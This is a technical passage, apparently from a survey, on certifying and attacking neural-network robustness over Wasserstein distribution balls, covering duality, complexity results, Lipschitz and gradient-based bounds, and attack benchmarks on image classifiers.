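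The search took an average of about 12 verifier runs and 3.5 hours of processor time per training image. The radii were similar for training and test images. For 11 of the 12 networks, a statistical test did not reject the hypothesis that the radii follow a log-normal distribution, a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. Fitting such a curve could give an estimate of the radii of unchecked images, but not a certificate, because each network was tested on fewer than a hundred or so images from each set, and failing to reject a curve doesn't prove that it is right.

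The measured radii can support a certificate. If the verifier has proved that an input is safe up to some distance, an adversary must move it at least that far to flip it. A calculation that flips the inputs with the smallest proved distances first can therefore overstate the adversary's success but not understate it. If the verifier could prove only 80% of the true distance for each of the ten inputs above, the order-1 guarantee would be 43% instead of 49%. That loss is modest compared with the loss from using yes-or-no verdicts, which guarantee 0% at radius 0.25 and 30% at the best single radius, just under 0.5.

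Checking each input at two radii instead of one can change which network looks better. Among the networks Bosman and colleagues measured, one was robust at radius 0.012 on 100% of the training images it classified correctly, and another on 93%. At 0.04, the figures were 49% and 66%. An order-1 ball of radius 0.012 around those images limits the average distance they move, so some can move farther than 0.012 if others move less. To be misclassified, each image must move at least as far as the larger of the two radii at which it was safe, or a minimum of zero if it was safe at neither. Moving the images with the smallest minimum distances first gives a guaranteed accuracy of about 34% for the first network, despite its perfect score at 0.012, and 44% for the second. These are lower bounds, so the true order-1 accuracies could still rank the other way, but a buyer who compared only the scores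 at 0.012 would have no reason to suspect that the ranking might reverse.

Critical radii are much harder to measure for images other than digits. Bosman and colleagues also tested networks on CIFAR-10 and a set of traffic-sign photographs, with a limit of one hour per run. For one CIFAR-10 network trained to resist attacks, 62% of the test images produced no answer at any radius. A certificate would have to assume that an arbitrarily small change could flip the network's answer on those images. For one traffic-sign network, every image had unanswered runs between the largest radius proved safe and the smallest radius with a known error. The gap averaged 0.048, or about 12 brightness levels out of 255. The time-outs cluster near the critical radius, which the cheapest-first rule needs.

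### Attacks that share the budget

Attacks on finite-order balls are easier to compute than certificates because they need only an upper estimate of each distance, but few researchers had tried them. Bai, Jiang and colleagues (2023) report in *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks* that researchers who trained networks against Wasserstein balls then tested them with ordinary per-input attacks. Their own attack moves some images further than others, though it still moves each image as a whole.

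Le, Dao and colleagues (2025), in *Tight Robustness Certificates and Wasserstein Distributional Attacks for Deep Neural Networks*, added weight splitting. Their attack distribution has two points for every test image. The original keeps a share $1-1/\kappa_i$ of the weight, and an altered copy with the same label gets the remaining $1/\kappa_i$, where $\kappa_i\ge1$. If $\kappa_i$ is 1, all the weight moves, as in a standard attack. If it is 2, half the weight moves and can travel twice as far for the same order-1 cost.

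In the simpler version of the attack, $\kappa$ is the same for all images. The stronger version, WDA++, takes up to a fixed number of steps from each image towards the most plausible wrong answers, stopping when the network's answer changes. It then uses a binary search along the last step to locate the boundary more precisely. After that, it sorts the images by distance and flips them from nearest to farthest until the budget runs out, splitting the last one.

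Le and colleagues ran these attacks on networks from RobustBench, a public collection of models trained to resist per-input attacks. They compared the results with those of AutoAttack, a standard suite of four per-input attacks. The radius is the largest change allowed to any one colour value. The networks below are named after their architectures.

| Network and test set | $\varepsilon$ | Unaltered images | AutoAttack (order infinity) | WDA++, order 2 | WDA++, order 1 |
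|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 46.46% | 32.90% |
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 93.69% | 63.89% | 46.04% | 36.27% |
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 73.85% | 39.18% | 10.85% | 6.71% |
| Swin-L with MeanSparse, ImageNet | 4/255 | 78.80% | 58.92% | 38.35% | 25.25% |

The first row is the CIFAR-10 network that did best under AutoAttack. Its worst-case accuracy is at most 46.46% over the order-2 ball and at most 32.90% over the order-1 ball. The true values could be lower, because the attack may have missed a smaller change that causes an error for some images. Most of the order-1 drop comes from choosing which images to make the network misclassify. When Le and colleagues used the simpler attack and moved half the weight of every image, accuracy fell only to 65.25%.

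The second network scores almost ten points lower than the first under AutoAttack but more than three points higher under the order-1 attack. As with the digit networks, a ranking at one per-input radius doesn't carry over to a ball of finite order. This comparison is less certain than the one for the digit networks, because both order-1 figures are upper bounds and the attack may have worked less well on the second network.

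Le and colleagues conclude that standard benchmarks significantly overestimate robustness. That is fair if a benchmark score is taken to cover all nearby distributions, but the benchmarks measure accuracy at order infinity, where their own attack found little new. Used alone as a per-input attack, it reduced the first network's accuracy to 74.05%, making it slightly less effective than AutoAttack. A stronger suite that included it reduced accuracy to 73.54%. Nearly all of the fall to 32.90% comes from enlarging the ambiguity set. This matters when comparing AutoAttack scores with certificates, because many certificates hold over the order-1 ball, which is a different set from the one AutoAttack tests.

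### Visibly altered images

A per-input radius is usually kept small so that nobody would notice the change, which means the correct label can't have changed. A finite-order ball has no such limit on single images, so it can include an X-ray altered so heavily that a radiologist would no longer make the original diagnosis, while the label stays fixed. A reasonable answer from the model would then count as an error.

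Some of the measured loss must be of this kind. Shifting every colour value by at most 127.5 levels can turn any photograph into a uniform grey square. With an average budget of 8 levels, an order-1 adversary can do this to about 6% of the images. A classifier gives all grey squares the same answer, so the adversary can pick images with other labels and take at least 6 points off the accuracy of any reasonably good CIFAR-10 model.

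This accounts for only a small part of the result for the strongest CIFAR-10 network, whose accuracy fell by 61 points. The budget was an average of 8 levels over all images, so the probability weight that the attack flipped moved by an average of at most 13 levels. At least 41 of those points came from images that the network still classified correctly under AutoAttack. Even if all the other flips had used none of the budget, these images moved by an average of no more than 20 levels, or 8% of the brightness range. Changes of that size may well be visible, but most would leave the subject of a photograph recognisable. A few images could still have changed much more, because the attack doesn't cap how far an image can move.

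A simple cap $R$ on how far each image may move stops the adversary at that distance even if it has budget left. In the ten-input example, a cap of 0.5 raises the worst-case accuracy at order 1 from 49% to 70%. The cap also makes per-input verification useful again, because certified accuracy at radius $R$ is then a lower bound on worst-case accuracy for every order.

Whether to cap how far each input can move depends on which changes the ball is meant to cover. Someone defending against a forger who must avoid notice can use a small cap, and then checking each input separately is enough. A hospital that expects a new scanner has less reason to rule out visible changes, because the scanner may alter some X-rays a great deal and others hardly at all, and radiologists may still be able to read them all.

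## How is the worst case over a Wasserstein ball computed, and where does that break down?

The rule of first moving the inputs closest to an error relies on the 0–1 loss, under which an adversary gains nothing by moving an input unless the move causes an error. Most losses used in training are graded. For example, a network that gives the true diagnosis a probability of 60% has a higher loss than one that gives it 90%, though both answers are right. The adversary then has to choose how far to move each piece of probability mass as well as which pieces to move. A duality theorem covers this case by replacing the adversary's budget with a penalty on movement.

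Without the theorem, the problem seems intractable, because the ball contains distributions of every shape and even testing whether a given one belongs to it can be intractable. The 2019 tutorial by Kuhn and colleagues gives an example in which one distribution is spread evenly over a high-dimensional cube and the other is concentrated on two points. Computing the Wasserstein distance between them is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as counting all the ways to make a logical formula true.

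### A price instead of a budget

In a Wasserstein ball of order $p$ and radius $\rho$ around $n$ test inputs $z_1,\dots,z_n$ with fixed labels, an adversary can move weight from each $z_i$ to other points $z$. The quantity $c(z,z_i)=d(z,z_i)^p$, averaged over all the weight, must be at most $\rho^p$. We then subtract a penalty of $\gamma c(z,z_i)$ from the adversary's objective for each unit of weight moved from $z_i$ to $z$, where $\gamma\ge0$.

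Let $Q$ be any distribution in the ball, and let $\pi$ be a transport plan that reaches it within the budget. Under this plan, $Z_0$ is the test input where a piece of weight starts and $Z$ is where it ends up. The average cost is at most $\rho^p$, so charging for the actual cost and refunding $\gamma\rho^p$ can't leave the adversary worse off:

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(Z)]\ \le\ \gamma\rho^p+\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\ell(Z)-\gamma\,c(Z,Z_0)\big].$$

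Nothing inside the last bracket links one test input to another, because the shared budget has gone. Weight that starts at $z_i$ therefore contributes at most

$$\varphi_\gamma(z_i)=\sup_{z}\big[\ell(z)-\gamma\,c(z,z_i)\big],$$

the highest loss that any destination offers after the adversary has paid for the journey. Averaging over the test inputs gives

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(Z)]\ \le\ \gamma\rho^p+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\varphi_\gamma(z_i).$$

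This holds for every distribution in the ball and at every price, so each price yields a certificate. The duality theorem adds that the best price leaves no gap:

$$\sup_{W_p(Q,P)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(Z)]=\inf_{\gamma\ge0}\Big\{\gamma\rho^p+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\varphi_\gamma(z_i)\Big\}.$$

To see why, blend two distributions half and half. The blend's loss is the average of their losses, and its transport cost is at most the average of their costs. The worst-case risk is therefore a concave function of the budget, meaning that it climbs less and less steeply. At any positive budget, some straight line touches the curve and never dips below it, and the slope of that line is the optimal $\gamma$. So $\gamma$ also measures how fast the worst-case loss rises with the budget. The 2024 survey by Kuhn and colleagues gives a short proof for any positive radius, provided that the loss takes the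 higher value wherever it jumps.

The theorem reduces a search over infinitely many distributions to a search for one number, $\gamma$, plus one maximisation per test input. With 10,000 test images, the verifier solves 10,000 separate problems at each trial value of $\gamma$. The total is a convex function of $\gamma$, so any local minimum is also the global one, and a few trial values are enough. If a worst-case distribution exists, there is one with at most $n+1$ points, so the weight of at most one test input needs to be split.

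The drawback of the dual problem is that each maximisation ranges over the whole input space. A per-input verifier working at radius 0.1 checks only points within 0.1 of the input, whereas the dual replaces that fixed limit with a penalty that grows with distance.

### An error a long way off

Suppose the inputs are single numbers and there is one test input, at 0. The loss is 0 at every point within distance 10 of the test input, and it is 1 at every point farther away. The test input passes a per-input check at radius 0.1, and the worst-case risk over the order-infinity Wasserstein ball of the same radius is 0.

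In an order-1 ball of radius 0.1, the adversary can move 1% of the weight a distance of 10. This uses the whole radius, since $0.01\times10=0.1$, and produces a risk of 0.01. The dual gives the same value. With multiplier $\gamma$, the adversary can either stay put and get 0, or move just over 10 and get a loss of 1 minus a penalty of $10\gamma$. So $\varphi_\gamma(0)=\max(1-10\gamma,\,0)$.

| Price $\gamma$ | Best loss after paying | Budget term $0.1\gamma$ | Bound on the risk |
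|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.505 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

All four bounds are true, and the lowest is exact. At $\gamma=0.1$ the adversary is indifferent between staying and leaving.

The dual also reproduces the result for the ten inputs in the last section. With $\gamma = 1$, an input at distance $D$ from an error has a maximum penalized loss of $1-D$, or 0 if $D$ is 1 or more. For the five inputs nearest to an error, this is 0.8, 0.7, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2, and the average over all ten inputs is 0.26. Adding the budget term of 0.25 gives 51%. Blanchet and Murthy's threshold $u^*$ is $1/\gamma$, the transport cost above which moving an input to an error would lower its penalized loss.

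The same reasoning shows how far the verifier has to search. If the loss lies between 0 and 1, then at order 1 the penalty for moving a point farther than $1/\gamma$ exceeds any possible gain in loss, so the verifier can ignore everything beyond that distance. The certified bound is always at least the ordinary test loss plus $\gamma\rho$. To prove that the loss rises by no more than 0.1, the verifier must therefore use a $\gamma$ of at most $0.1/\rho$ and search out to at least $10\rho$. Markov's inequality gave the same factor of ten for yes-or-no verdicts. In the example, where the loss rises by only 0.01, the verifier has to search out to a hundred times the radius.

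### Why the maximisation is hard

For a neural network, a local search for the maximum of $\ell(z)-\gamma\,c(z,z_i)$ can stop at a local maximum below the global one, just as a local search can miss the smallest margin in per-input verification. Sinha and colleagues use the result of Katz and colleagues to prove that finding the highest loss of a ReLU network over a box of inputs is NP-hard in general.

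Their lemma doesn't include a penalty for moving the input, but adding one doesn't make the problem easier. In Soltanalian's networks, which encode logical formulas, the highest output differs by at least a third between a formula with a solution and one without. Multiplying the output by a large enough number makes this difference larger than the penalty for moving across the whole box. Solving the penalized problem would then also decide whether the formula has a solution.

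Attack algorithms search uphill, which is good enough for a lower bound on the worst-case risk, but putting the attack's value into the dual formula can produce a false certificate. In the one-number example, the loss is flat around 0, so an uphill search never leaves the test input and returns a best loss of 0 for every penalty $\gamma$. The formula then gives $0.1\gamma$, which approaches 0 as $\gamma$ is lowered. The supposed certificate is therefore a risk of 0, when the true worst-case risk is 0.01.

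A certificate needs an upper bound on $\varphi_\gamma$ for every test input, but the bound needn't be exact and can come from any valid method. If the verifier can't resolve an input, it can use the highest possible loss as the bound.

### Losses that allow an exact answer

Convex optimisation can compute the worst case over a Wasserstein ball for many losses of practical interest, as Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn showed in *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (2015). Before then, Wasserstein problems were thought to be harder than ordinary optimisation under uncertainty.

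The broadest class consists of losses that are the maximum of $J$ concave functions. Every local maximum of a concave function is global, so a computer can reliably maximise each function minus the weighted transport cost and take the largest result. The 2024 survey by Kuhn and colleagues combines these problems with the choice of weight into a single convex program with about $nJ$ constraints. The transport cost and the set of allowed inputs must be convex, so inputs can be limited to a brightness range, for example. Zhen, Kuhn and Wiesemann (2021), in *Mathematical Foundations of Robust and Distributionally Robust Optimization*, derive a matching program that finds the worst distribution. Solving both programs produces an attack and a certificate with the same value.

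The survey notes that a maximum of concave pieces can approximate any continuous loss on a closed and bounded set as closely as desired, although the number of pieces, $J$, may have to be large. A ReLU network's scores are piecewise linear and can be written exactly in this form, but $J$ can grow with the number of linear regions, which is exponential in the worst case. The exact program therefore exists but can be too large to write down.

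Convex losses have a simpler formula at order 1, if the inputs can take any value. The worst-case risk is then exactly

$$\mathbb{E}_P[\ell(Z)]+\rho K,$$

where $K$ is the Lipschitz constant of the loss. For a general loss this is only an upper bound. Logistic regression, which feeds a weighted sum of measurements into a smooth convex loss, is an example. If its average test loss is 0.30, its Lipschitz constant is 2 and the radius is 0.05, the worst-case loss is 0.40. The dual explains why. Below a price of $K$, the adversary gains without limit by travelling ever farther in the steepest direction, so the bound is infinite. At a price of $K$ or more, no journey pays, and $\varphi_\gamma$ equals the ordinary loss.

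No single distribution reaches this worst case. The tutorial by Kuhn and colleagues illustrates this with a test point at 0 and a loss of $\max(0,z-1)$. Moving a fraction $1/m$ of the weight a distance of $m\rho$ uses exactly the budget and, once $m\rho$ exceeds 1, produces a loss of $\rho-1/m$. As $m$ grows, less weight moves farther away and the loss approaches $\rho$. In real images, weight can't move arbitrarily far because brightness values are limited, so the formula may overstate the risk.

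Even for a convex loss, $K$ can be hard to compute. The tutorial's example is a linear function plus the Euclidean length of a linearly transformed input. Finding its Lipschitz constant is NP-hard in general when distance means the largest change in any one coordinate. Quadratic losses are easier when the Wasserstein distance has order 2, the distance between inputs is Euclidean, and the inputs are unrestricted. The worst case can then be found by solving a semidefinite program, a standard kind of convex problem over matrices, even if the loss curves upwards in some directions and downwards in others.

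Such losses suit linear classifiers, linear regression and many problems in operations research, but a deep network composed with almost any loss is neither convex nor concave in its input.

### Raising the price until one peak is left

Sinha and colleagues extended this approach to some deep networks. If the cost is the squared Euclidean distance, subtracting $\gamma$ times the cost curves the function downwards in every direction. When $\gamma$ is large enough, the function has only one peak, and gradient ascent from the test input is guaranteed to converge to it.

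How high the price must be depends on how sharply the loss curves. Let $L$ be the *smoothness constant*, the largest rate at which the slope of the loss can change as the input moves. Sinha and colleagues show that the function has a single peak whenever $\gamma$ is above $L$. Their condition covers any cost that curves at least as much as half the squared distance. With the full squared distance, any price above $L/2$ is enough. The certificate is then the same expression as before, at order 2 and with the price held high:

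$$\sup_{W_2(Q,P)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(Z)]\ \le\ \gamma\rho^2+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\varphi_\gamma(z_i).$$

The bound around a test sample holds for any fixed weights, so it can certify a model after training. Sinha and colleagues present it alongside their own training algorithm, but the derivation doesn't depend on how the weights were obtained. Their bound for the whole population adds a term for sampling error, which they concede may be too large for practical use in security-critical applications.

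ReLU networks don't qualify because the slope of a ReLU jumps at zero, which makes $L$ infinite, so no finite penalty is large enough. Sinha and colleagues recommend smooth units such as the ELU, which outputs $z$ when $z$ is positive and $e^z-1$ when it is negative. That advice is useful before training, but a hospital that already has a ReLU network can't swap its units without getting a different model.

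The 0–1 loss is not smooth either, so the certificate has to be for a graded loss such as *cross-entropy*, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the true diagnosis. A bound on cross-entropy also limits the error rate, because when the network is wrong, it assigns the true diagnosis a probability of at most one half, which makes the loss at least 0.69. If the worst-case average loss is at most 0.07, the worst-case error rate is at most 0.07/0.69, or about 10%.

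The choice of distance also matters. Most verification benchmarks measure distance by the largest change to any pixel. Sinha and colleagues point out that their guarantee fails if the cost is the square of this distance, because that cost doesn't curve in every direction. The cost used at order 1, which is the distance without squaring, doesn't either, since it grows linearly along any straight line away from the test input.

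### Why the certificate covers only small radii

The certificate is exact at one radius, the root-mean-square distance that the inputs move in the solved maximisations. This distance is short when the penalty weight $\gamma$ is large. At each maximum, the slope of the loss equals the slope of the distance penalty, so the input moves by the slope of the loss divided by $2\gamma$. At larger radii the bound still holds, but $\gamma\rho^2$ keeps growing while $\gamma$ can't fall below the level that guarantees a single maximum.

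A small change to the one-number example shows how severe this can be. The loss now rises smoothly from 0 to 1 between distances 10 and 10.1, instead of jumping at 10. This requires a smoothness constant of at least 400, so the penalty multiplier on squared distance must be at least 200. For an order-2 ball of radius 0.1, the certificate is then at least $200\times0.1^2=2$, which is vacuous because the loss never exceeds 1. The true worst-case risk is about 0.0001, because the adversary can move only about one ten-thousandth of the probability mass far enough to reach the rise.

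The test input is far from the steep part, but that part sets $L$ for the whole input space. A multiplier of 0.02 would give a much better certificate of 0.0002, because moving probability mass farther than about 7 would add more penalty than loss, and the loss is zero within that distance. But a verifier can use this multiplier only if it can prove that the loss stays at zero out to distance 7, which is a per-input check at seventy times the radius.

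Sinha and colleagues checked the curvature condition on handwritten digits. It held for 98% of the training images for one network, but failed for more than 10% for another trained with half the transport penalty. They call computing the curvature at each data point an approximate check. It doesn't prove a value of $L$, just as measuring slopes at the test points doesn't prove a Lipschitz constant. They also state that their method becomes a heuristic against large perturbations. The 2024 survey by Kuhn and colleagues likewise describes the approach as assuming that the required level of robustness is sufficiently small.

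### Harder in principle, or only in practice?

Per-input verification and computing the worst case over a Wasserstein ball are both NP-hard for ReLU networks, but that doesn't show which is harder. For the error rate, they are about equally hard in theory. To see why, suppose the only test input is correctly classified and its nearest error is at distance $D$. Its worst-case error rate at order 1 is $\rho/D$, or 1 if $D$ is less than $\rho$. The rate therefore reaches 20% exactly when there is an error within $5\rho$, which a single per-input check can determine.

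The argument also works in the other direction. Given $n$ test inputs, a complete per-input verifier can find each distance to any chosen precision by binary search. Moving the inputs with the smallest distances first then gives the worst-case error rate. The number of verifier calls grows only in proportion to the number of inputs times the number of digits required. A fast algorithm for one problem would therefore give a fast algorithm for the other, so computing the worst-case error rate of a ReLU network over a Wasserstein ball is not in a harder complexity class than verifying single inputs.

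*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization* (2025) proves a difference in difficulty for another quantity, *regret*, which is how much worse a decision performs than the best alternative for the same distribution. The paper studies losses that are the maximum of several linear functions. For a class of these, the worst-case risk over a Wasserstein ball is tractable, and so is the worst-case regret when the adversary picks a single outcome from a set. But computing the worst-case regret over a Wasserstein ball is NP-hard, and so is deciding whether it reaches two thirds. For any one alternative, a penalty on the distance moved still lets each input be handled separately. But the adversary must also find the alternative that makes the regret largest, and because it must be the same for every input, the inputs can no longer be handled separately. A hospital would face this problem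 if it asked how far its network could fall behind the best available network at an unknown site, instead of how often its network could be wrong.

For ordinary risk, the extra difficulty is practical. The equivalence counts a check at radius $10\rho$ as one call to the verifier, the same as a check at $\rho$, but in a real network the larger ball has many more unstable units and can take far longer to check. The equivalence also assumes that every call returns an answer. Bosman and colleagues got no answer for 62% of the test images on one CIFAR-10 network, so those runs can't certify an error rate below 62% on any Wasserstein ball, however small.

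## How loose are the bounds that can be computed?

The exact worst case over a Wasserstein ball cannot feasibly be computed for most deep networks, and the certificate of Sinha and colleagues is useful only for smooth networks at small radii. Researchers otherwise use three substitutes, each of which adds to the average test loss an allowance for how much the loss could rise as the data move. The Lipschitz bound calculates this allowance from the steepest slope anywhere, the first-order estimate uses the slopes at the test inputs, and the concave certificate uses the largest rise within each distance.

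### The Lipschitz bound

With $K$ again standing for the Lipschitz constant of the loss, the certificate for a Wasserstein ball of any order $p$ is

$$\sup_{W_p(Q,P)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(Z)]\ \le\ \mathbb{E}_P[\ell(Z)]+K\rho.$$

The order doesn't matter, because the order-1 ball contains every other Wasserstein ball of the same radius.

The 0–1 loss jumps from 0 to 1, so it has no finite $K$, and a verifier must again bound the cross-entropy and divide by 0.69. Suppose a hospital wants to prove that a network with an average cross-entropy of 0.05 keeps its error rate below 20% at radius 8/255. The worst-case cross-entropy must then stay below 0.139, so $K$ can be at most about 2.8.

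A valid $K$ is usually found by multiplying the *norms* of the layers. A layer's norm is the largest factor by which it can stretch a change in its input. ReLU units never stretch a change, so the product of the norms limits how fast the scores can change. This product is quick to compute but usually far larger than the smallest valid $K$.

The two-unit network from the hand-worked verification example shows why. The true diagnosis leads by

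$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x+1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+0.4.$$

The first layer feeds $x$ to both units, so a change of 1 in $x$ becomes a change of $(1,1)$, which has length $\sqrt2$. The second layer subtracts one unit's output from the other's and also has norm $\sqrt2$, so the product of the two norms is 2. But the lead rises at a rate of 1 between −1 and 0 and is flat everywhere else, so the true constant is 1. The product is larger because the second layer stretches most when the two units change in opposite directions, and the first layer always changes them in the same direction.

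The excess multiplies with depth. If the constant 0.4 is replaced by −1, the formula leaves numbers between −1 and 0 unchanged and clips all others to the nearest end of that range. Applying it ten times has the same effect as applying it once, so a network of ten such blocks still has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but the product of its norms is $2^{10}$, or 1,024. At a radius of 0.01, that product gives a bound of 10.24 on the change in output, although the output never varies by more than 1.

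### The steepest slope can be in the wrong place

Even a bound that uses the true Lipschitz constant can overstate the worst-case risk. Le and colleagues give an example with a single test point at 2. The loss is $|x|$ when $x$ is between −1 and 1, and $\tfrac12|x|+\tfrac12$ elsewhere. Its Lipschitz constant is 1, so the bound allows the risk to rise by the full radius of the order-1 ball, but the worst-case risk rises by only half the radius. The loss has a slope of 1 only between −1 and 1, where it is lower than at the test point, so moving probability there would not increase the risk.

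The Lipschitz constant also overstates how much an adversary can gain in the two-unit network. The network's cross-entropy is $\ln(1+e^{-\text{lead}})$, which is 0.220 at a test input of $x=1$ and never exceeds 0.513. The steepest slope of this loss, which is its Lipschitz constant, is 0.40 and occurs just to the right of $x=-1$. An adversary starting from 1 must cross a flat stretch before climbing to the highest loss, so it gains 0.293 over a distance of 2. That is 0.146 per unit of distance, a little over a third of the Lipschitz constant.

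A constant computed only near the test inputs would often be smaller than $K$, but at a finite order the adversary can move some weight out of the region where it holds. A local constant can still be used if the loss lies between 0 and 1. Suppose the loss rises by at most $K_R$ per unit of distance along any move of length up to $R$ from a test input. A longer move raises the loss by at most 1, which is less than $1/R$ per unit, so the larger of $K_R$ and $1/R$ can replace $K$ in the bound. As with certified radii, $R$ must be at least ten times $\rho$ for the bound to limit the rise in expected loss to 0.1.

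### Slopes from activation patterns

For ReLU networks, Le and colleagues use a constant that accounts for how the layers interact. Once every unit is fixed as active or inactive, the scores are linear in the input. Their slopes form a matrix $J_D$, where $D$ is the pattern of active units. The worst-case cross-entropy over an order-1 ball then satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_P[\ell]+k\rho\ \le\ \sup_{W_1(Q,P)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]\ \le\ \mathbb{E}_P[\ell]+K\rho,\qquad K=2^{1/r}\max_D\|J_D\|.$$

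The maximum is over the patterns that some input produces. Distance is Euclidean when $r = 2$ and is the largest change to any pixel when $r = \infty$. The norm of $J_D$ is the largest change in the scores per unit of movement, and the factor $2^{1/r}$ converts a change in the scores into a change in the loss.

The lower slope $k$ comes from an explicit attack. Le and colleagues look for a direction in which an input can move indefinitely without any unit switching, while a wrong class's score rises relative to the right class's at a constant rate. The largest such rate is $k$. The adversary moves a small amount of probability weight very far in that direction, using less weight as the distance grows to stay within the budget.

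The two bounds are equal if the input can keep moving forever in the steepest direction without leaving the steepest pattern, and if all of that steepness goes into one wrong score gaining on the right one. For example, take a single unit $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ whose output is added to the wrong score and subtracted from the right one. As $x$ grows, the wrong score gains on the right one at a rate of 2, and both $k$ and $K$ equal 2.

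The bounds differ for the two-unit network. When $x$ is positive, both scores rise at a rate of 1, so $J_D$ has Euclidean norm $\sqrt2$ and $K$ is 2. But the difference between the scores is constant there, and both scores are constant for $x$ below −1, so $k$ is 0. The true rate from the test input at 1 is 0.146. The theorem's upper bound is no better here than the product of norms.

Finding $K$ requires a search over activation patterns, whose number can grow exponentially, although Le and colleagues call their characterisation exact and tractable. They demonstrate matching bounds on a network with two inputs, two classes and 8 hidden units. Eight units could in principle have 256 patterns, but with two inputs at most 37 can occur. They acknowledge that scanning every pattern is impractical for the lower bound, and offer a weaker version that uses only the patterns at the test points. The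 same shortcut would not give a valid upper bound, because an omitted pattern could be the steepest. Their experiments on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet compare attacks rather than certificates.

The lower bound also requires inputs that can grow without limit. Pixel brightness can't, so for images only the upper bound is guaranteed.

For networks with smooth units, Le and colleagues state a similar theorem, with $K$ based on the steepest slope at any input. The upper bound is again the Lipschitz bound. The lower bound uses the steepest slope at which a wrong score gains on the right one, but the theorem doesn't require that slope to continue, so the lower bound can't hold in general. Suppose one class scores $\tanh(x)$, an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and 1, and the other always scores 0. The steepest slope is 1, so the theorem would put the worst-case loss above 2 at radius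 2, but this network's cross-entropy never exceeds 1.32.

Transformers have smooth units, so the upper bound applies to them. Each layer contains an attention block and a feed-forward block, and each block adds its output to its input. The bound therefore multiplies two factors per layer, each equal to 1 plus the block's constant. If every factor were 2, the product for a 12-layer transformer would be $2^{24}$, or about 17 million.

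The constant for attention also grows with the square root of the input length $n$, so the bound for $H$ layers grows as $n^{H/2}$. At 12 layers, doubling the input length multiplies the bound by 64. Using the largest-pixel distance multiplies it by a further factor, the square root of $n$ times the number of classes. A real transformer may be far less sensitive than the formula implies, but a loss certificate in the millions is still useless.

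### Estimating from gradients

The first-order estimate replaces the steepest slope anywhere with the slopes at the test inputs. Bai and colleagues take the formula from a 2021 result by Bartl, Drapeau, Obłój and Wiesel. For order $p$ above 1, it is

$$\sup_{W_p(Q,P)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]\ \approx\ \mathbb{E}_P[\ell]+\rho\,\Big(\mathbb{E}_P\big[\|\nabla_x\ell\|_*^{\,q}\big]\Big)^{1/q},\qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1.$$

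Here $\|\nabla_x\ell\|_*$ is the steepest rate at which the loss rises as the input moves. The formula uses the average of this rate at order infinity, where $q$ is 1, and its root mean square at order 2.

Approximating the loss as linear near each test input shows where this comes from. Moving an input with slope $g$ a distance $d$ raises its loss by $gd$, and the adversary divides the budget to maximize the average increase. Suppose two inputs have slopes 1 and 3 and the radius is 0.1. At order infinity, the adversary moves both by 0.1, and the average loss rises by 0.2. At order 2, it moves the first by 0.045 and the second by 0.134, and the average loss rises by 0.224.

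For the two-unit network, the estimated rise in loss is zero because the loss is flat at $x=1$. The true rise over an order-2 ball is about $0.073\rho^2$ for small radii, which becomes negligible compared with $\rho$ as the radius shrinks. Over an order-1 ball, the true rise is $0.146\rho$, because even a small radius allows a little probability mass to move to the point of highest loss. The estimate therefore misses the main term for the order-1 ball, however small the radius is.

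Computing the estimate takes roughly one gradient per image. Bai and colleagues timed it together with a one-step attack based on the same gradients, using batches of 100 CIFAR-10 images. For the WideResNet-70-16 architecture, the two calculations took 1.46 seconds, while AutoAttack took 2,369 seconds.

They turn the estimated loss into an estimate of accuracy by comparing it with the loss on images the network already gets wrong. Let $v$ be the average test loss, $w$ the average loss on misclassified images, and $s$ the estimated rise. The estimated share of accuracy that survives is at least

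$$\frac{w-v-s}{w-v}.$$

If $v$ is 0.5, $w$ is 2.5 and $s$ is 0.2, the network keeps at least 90% of its accuracy. This is because the adversary must raise the loss by a certain amount to turn a correct answer into an error, so a small rise allows only a few errors.

Bai and colleagues call the results certified bounds, but the derivation relies on a doubtful assumption. It assumes that, for every distribution in the ball, the correctly classified images as a group move a negligible distance compared with $\rho$. This is false when every image shifts by $\rho$ and none of the network's answers change.

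The estimates can still be compared with attacks. The table shows the share of accuracy that one WideResNet-70-16 kept. The radius is measured by the largest change to any colour value.

| Order and radius | One-step attack | Stronger attack | First-order lower estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinity, 2/255 | 95.95% | 95.44% | 93.75% |
| Infinity, 4/255 | 91.64% | 89.73% | 86.91% |
| Order 2, 0.5/255 | 98.65% | 98.09% | 90.91% |
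| Order 2, 1/255 | 97.87% | 96.61% | 86.03% |

At order infinity, the estimate is within 3 percentage points of the stronger attack's result. At order 2 and radius 1/255, it is more than 10 points lower. Across the 60 networks that Bai and colleagues tested with this distance, the gap at that radius ranged from about 2 to 20 points.

A lower estimate could stay below the attack's result and still be too high, because the attack may not have found the worst case. The comparison for order 2 used Bai and colleagues' own attack. At the larger radius of 8/255, that attack reduced the accuracy of another WideResNet-70-16 to 55.17%, while Le and colleagues' later attack reduced it to 41.80%.

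At order infinity and radius 8/255, the estimates for some networks were higher than their measured accuracy under AutoAttack, so those estimates cannot be valid lower bounds. Bai and colleagues explain that most of the networks are outside the range where the loss is approximately linear, so the formula underestimates how much the loss rises.

Replacing the linear approximation with the loss found by a multi-step attack can improve the estimate. Five steps take about five times as long as the original estimate, and 50 steps take about 50 times as long. The result still isn't a certificate, because the attack can miss the worst case.

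### Measuring how fast the loss can grow

Chu's concave certificate, in a paper revised in April 2026, lies between these two approaches. It starts from the *growth rate* of the loss at a test input $z$, the most that the loss can rise when the input moves no further than $t$:

$$\Delta(z,t)=\sup_{d(z',z)\le t}\big[\ell(z')-\ell(z)\big].$$

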